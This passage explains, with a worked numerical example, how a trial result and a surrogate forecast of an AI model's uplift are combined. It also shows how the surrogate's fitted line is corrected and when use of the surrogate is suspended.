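A trial gives the developer a better estimate of the tested model's uplift. It also helps the surrogate's builder correct the surrogate, but that improvement is much smaller.

Suppose the forecast U is 3, with an error of 0.4 on the log scale, and the trial measures a U of 2, with an error of 0.3. Weighting each by its precision, as with expert estimates, gives a combined U of 2.3 with an error of 0.24. The chance that the true uplift exceeds 5 falls from 10% to less than 0.1%, so the developer can release the model without extra safeguards.

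For the next model, the builder has to divide the forecast error into two parts. One is uncertainty about the height of the line, which affects every forecast. The other is the way individual models differ from the line, which a trial of one model can't reduce for another. The total variance is 0.4², or 0.16. If 0.06 of that comes from the line and 0.10 from individual models, the correction to the line is:

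shift = (ln 2 − ln 3) × 0.06 / (0.16 + 0.3²) = −0.41 × 0.24 ≈ −0.10

The next model with the same benchmark scores gets a forecast of 2.7 instead of 3. The forecast's error falls only from 0.40 to 0.38, so the developer will need a trial nearly as often as before. The trial would improve later forecasts more if more of the error came from the fitted line, which is likely when there have been very few trials or when the new model's scores are far from those of earlier models.

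The builder should make these corrections whether or not the result is welcome, and add every completed trial to the data. It also helps to decide in advance how far a result must be from the forecast to suspend use of the surrogate. In this example, 95% of measured results should fall between 1.1 and 8, allowing for error in both the forecast and the trial. If a result falls outside that range, it would be safer to stop using the surrogate to skip trials until the builder finds the cause or trials of similar models show that the forecasts are accurate again, even though a single such result could be due to chance.
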